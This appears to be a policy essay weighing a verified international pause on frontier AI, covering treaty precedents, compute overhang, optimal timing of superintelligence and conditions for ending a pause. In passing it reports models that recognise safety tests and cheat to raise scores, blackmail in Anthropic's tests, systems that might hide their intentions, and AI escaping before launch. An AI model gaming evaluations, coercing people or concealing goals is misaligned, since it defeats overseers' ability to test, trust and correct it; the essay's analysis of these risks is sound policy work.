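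Sceptics doubt that the talks will get as far as these details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips, companies and military uses leaves any AI safety discussion vulnerable to disputes about access and verification. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators kept chip export controls out of their September proposal for such a system. That may have made the proposal easier to discuss, but a verified pause would have to deal with chips first. Chinese officials who already suspect a plan to contain their country may see American inspectors as part of it.

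In November 2026, Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how China and the United States might verify AI commitments. It discusses human oversight, technical proofs and checks built into computing infrastructure. The scholars say these methods vary in maturity and need further testing with governments and companies. The two governments could begin that testing without agreeing to a pause, and might learn which kinds of access each would accept.

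### What earlier treaties could check

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for inspecting AI. Its inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium at declared sites, and can take samples that reveal traces of undeclared work. At first they concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country, which an AI agency could do from the start.

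The comparison with the nuclear treaty fails in two ways. Bomb material has few civilian uses, whereas millions of people use AI chips every day, and a chip carries no lasting trace of the model it trained. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons while the rest agreed not to acquire any, but a pause would mainly restrain the United States and China, the two countries with the most to give up.

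Biological weapons are a worse precedent. The convention that banned them came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, partly because the laboratories and equipment that produce weapons can also produce vaccines. The Soviet Union helped establish the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

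A repressive state kept thousands of potential informants quiet for well over a decade, which makes the 1 percent used above seem optimistic. The case closely resembles a ban on AI research, because in both, permitted and forbidden work use the same people and tools. It is less relevant to large training runs, because germ research doesn't require a data center full of chips. And since the convention had no inspectors, we can't infer from its failure how much inspectors would have found.

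The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was far more successful. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of which came from fairly few companies. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018, they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

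Companies could replace those chemicals with others, and no army needed them to win a war. AGI has no such substitute and could have great military value. Secret training runs leave nothing in the air for other countries to measure. The scientists took about six years to notice the extra CFC-11. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, but with a similar delay, other countries would be far too late to stop a training run that lasts 16 weeks.

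## What a pause would do to safety, and how it would end

A pause that every country kept would make AI safer only if researchers could use the time well and the pause ended without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would probably meet neither condition. She expected safety researchers to be limited to weak models, AI to advance faster once the pause ended, and some developers to continue in secret or in less careful countries.

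### Whether safety research would stall

People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. Belrose thought a pause would interrupt this process by confining alignment researchers to GPT-4, which she believed developers could already align pretty well. She saw the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a preview of such a pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory, and in her view little of it proved useful.

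This objection was strong in 2023, when Amodei also doubted that anyone could use the time, but it is much weaker now. A pause that began today would leave researchers with models that act as agents, and that recognise safety tests and cheat to raise their scores in ways nobody can reliably prevent. Researchers would also keep the AI systems that now run experiments for them.

The objection is partly right. Some failures, like the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, appear only when models gain new abilities, so the next generation may have faults that today's models lack. Nobody has measured how long researchers can keep learning from one generation before they need the next. If they learn most in the first year, they would learn more from several short pauses at successive levels of ability than from one long pause.

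The effect of a pause on safety also depends on what companies do with their chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a pause removes the danger of training a stronger model but not the danger of running existing ones. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only add months of exposure to that second danger.

A pause is a poor substitute for giving safety researchers more compute. By Gan's formulas, safety research would move at half its usual speed under the AI Futures Project's stopgap, in which all compute serves customers. It would move at about twice its usual speed if the companies instead gave safety researchers all the compute they had been using for capability research.

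### How an overhang builds

An overhang can build up even if everyone obeys the rules:

1. Governments stop large training runs, but factories keep making chips, which companies buy to serve their customers.
2. Researchers keep finding better training methods through small experiments.
3. The pause ends, and developers use the extra chips and the better methods in the same training run.
4. The next model is several steps ahead of the last one, and nobody has had a chance to study the models that would have come between them.

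*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

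The table shows how much more a training run could achieve after a two-year pause, measured as an equivalent increase in compute. It uses growth rates of 4.5 times a year for compute and 3 times a year, the lowest estimate, for methods.

| What the pause stops | Possible jump | Main cost |
|---|---:|---|
| Large training runs only | 180 times | Later access to better models |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 9 times | Less computing power for all users |
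| Training runs and research on methods | 20 times | Limits on ordinary science, including some safety work |
| All three | None | All of these costs |

The figures for chips are probably too high. Much of that growth came from companies spending more on each training run, and they might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. Belrose counted only improvements in price and performance, which she expected to double every two and a half years, so chips would contribute a factor of 1.7 over two years and 16 over ten. Better methods are therefore the larger worry in a short pause, and they are much harder to stop.

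Extra chips would make even existing models more useful, because users could run them for longer or run more copies at once. Belrose made this point about models that "brainstorm" before answering. The point matters more now because copies of a model can do AI research.

Governments could also let the overhang build up and then control how fast developers use it. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff while its compute keeps doubling every six months. If it then puts half its compute back into capability research, as before, the takeoff lasts only about 11 months. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 52 percent. It would have fallen to 40 percent if compute had not grown, so the overhang removes about a third of the pause's benefit.

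The company could avoid this loss by using only an eighth of its compute for capability research after the pause. Because its compute has quadrupled, an eighth is enough to follow the original 18-month schedule, and the company can spend the three eighths this frees on safety. The model leaves out better methods discovered during the pause, which would make the required share even smaller. Regulators would also have to keep limiting research after the pause officially ended, when companies would be most eager to catch up. Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause so carefully.

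Growing compute makes a pause harder to maintain as well as to end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up by cheating at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years of growth in compute. The leader would then have less time to respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring. The agreement stops being worth that expense after about 19 months. It lasts about 25 months if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

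These estimates depend on values that Gan assumed. But the AI Futures Project's main plan would pause AI for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of the estimates. A pause that long would probably need a limit on chip production.

### Who would carry on

In her third objection, Belrose assumed that some countries would not join the pause. She expected illegal laboratories to rent chips abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety to move to places where they could still work. An agreement among all the main countries would remove many of those places, but secret work would still be possible.

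Open-weight models have made part of this worry more serious. In 2023, an illegal laboratory would have had to build a good model almost from scratch, but today it could download one only months behind the frontier and use it to write much of the code for its successor. It would still need a great many chips to get far ahead of everyone else, so it is more likely to improve an existing model than to do that.

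A government could also weaken a pause by exempting national security work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such an exemption would shift AI work from companies to the military, where it might have less public oversight, focus more on destructive uses and involve less competent alignment research.

### Whether to pause before or after AGI

Bostrom argues that the best course for people now alive may be to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it.

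His basic calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If the only options were to build it now or never, building it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. That threshold would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years.

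Waiting is often better than either option. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, a year's wait would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, which barely makes up for the people who would die in the meantime. The best wait is then only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years.

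Faster safety research often shortens the best wait, because the risk falls sooner. If research halved a 50 percent risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years. With no safety progress, waiting would not reduce the risk, and the best choice in this version of the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95 percent risk. In other versions, which give less weight to distant years of life, the best choice would then be never to launch.

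Bostrom favours a pause after AGI exists because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI, 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If researchers could learn as quickly from today's models, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI.

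The argument also depends on whether developers can safely hold a finished AGI while they study it. Bostrom's model places the danger of an AI catastrophe at launch, but a system could escape or be stolen before then. Gan's model includes the danger of keeping a powerful model in use. According to his formulas, a pause during roughly the last two months of the takeoff would raise the total risk, even if safety research continued at its usual rate. But his model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, which makes a late pause look worse than it might be.

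A late pause would also be hard to arrange. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead to work on safety, but concedes that leads are now only a few months long. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period. They would have to negotiate this in advance, and would still be racing until the pause began.

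In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who criticised Anthropic's 14-day wait, objects on moral grounds that the argument leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

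Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that governments give far more weight to their present citizens than to everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that favoring present citizens is very different from not minding if humanity died out. That seems right. If someone gives even moderate weight to future generations, extinction becomes much worse, while a few years' delay does those generations little harm.

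The result also depends on how people feel about risking their lives. Bostrom finds that waits become somewhat longer if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a much stronger effect when the benefit of AI is economic growth. A planner whose caution exceeds a fairly ordinary level would tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI made the economy grow. Much of Bostrom's case for speed therefore depends on AI extending lives, not just making people richer.

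### When standing still is dangerous too

A pause could leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats to humanity's survival combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

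*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general case for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, its co-author, also argued that a safety treaty was unrealistic. In the paper's simplest model, the danger in any year depends on the level of technology, so if progress stopped for good, the danger would never go away. A danger of 0.1 percent a year would give humanity a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage.

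They also argue that richer societies spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and can more easily afford it. Danger might therefore rise at first as technology advances and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have. In the December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could well be high.

The result changes if the danger comes from making each new discovery rather than from living with existing technology. In the simplest case, each discovery carries the same risk whenever someone makes it, so going faster doesn't change the total risk, while stopping prevents the risks from discoveries not yet made. Training a model with unknown abilities looks much like this case. If running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another, faster progress can increase the total risk, though better policy may offset the increase.

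More importantly for AI, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, all technologies speed up together. They also give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In that case, speeding up the technology alone can reduce the chance of lasting survival to zero. An AI pause does the reverse by slowing capability research while safety research continues. Their argument is therefore good evidence against permanent stagnation but much weaker evidence against a pause of a few years.

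Rivalry could also mean that wealth does little to make countries more careful. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are.

If dangers other than AI carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year and superintelligence would remove them, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of risk. The pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, safety research would have to cut it by more than a twentieth in those five years.

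### What would end a pause

A pause needs a rule for deciding when development can resume. Finke looked for one in earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies that the treaty ends once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave before then.

Finke judges possible rules by four criteria, listed here in his order of importance. A good rule should track the real danger accurately, leave countries enough control over their own affairs that they don't break the agreement, let everyone verify that the condition has been met, and preferably have worked before. The table shows his grades.

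| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verification | Countries' control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

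Preparedness is the only condition for ending a pause with a high grade for accuracy, and it depends largely on safety research. Researchers might have to convince experts that alignment methods work, prove that a system stays within set limits, explain a capable model's outputs through its internal workings, or build a capable model that nobody could trick into causing harm. Countries would also need plans for problems such as mass unemployment, but those plans wouldn't make an uncontrollable system safe.

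A condition can be hard to meet even if it sounds easy to test. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

The other conditions for ending a pause still require safety research. A fixed date may arrive before anyone knows how to control the next system. A period without incidents during a pause is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could deliberately cause an incident. A global project would still have to decide when it could safely continue. Without safety research, governments would eventually have to choose between resuming at much the same risk and never resuming.

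Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The member countries would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. The pause would give scientists time to work out what to test for, but a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposal and wait for the pause to run out.

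Any member could also withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members could resume in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. Finke's shorter period protects members better against outsiders, but it also lets a member prepare quietly to resume and then leave legally within four months. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

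### Whether a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, worried more about pauses that never end. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no predictable end date. They could pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or write rules so strict that nobody could meet them. Germany's 2011 suspension of some nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

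An AI pause could easily go the same way if developers had to prove that their systems were safe. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove this within decades, because a system might hide its intentions. An overhang would make the problem worse. Governments that feared a sudden jump would have a reason to keep extending the pause, and each extension would make the possible jump larger.

He thought a pause lasting decades would require something close to a world government, and perhaps a global police state, because training would keep getting cheaper. Even a temporary regime like that could do lasting damage to political culture. People would also lose years of medical and economic progress.

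Critics replied that countries would abandon a pause before they accepted a police state. That is probably true of most democracies, but an open-ended pause might then collapse, leaving developers free to use the whole overhang at once. Others argued that governments could lift the pause for each kind of AI system once experts found it safe. This is a better answer, although it again depends on safety research producing evidence that experts can use.

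Past moratoriums give mixed evidence on how likely an endless pause is. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some DNA experiments fairly quickly, whereas the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty that is still in force. Governments can reduce the risk of an endless pause by setting an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to continue the pause must win the argument again. But this also helps anyone who wants to resume the race, because they only have to wait.
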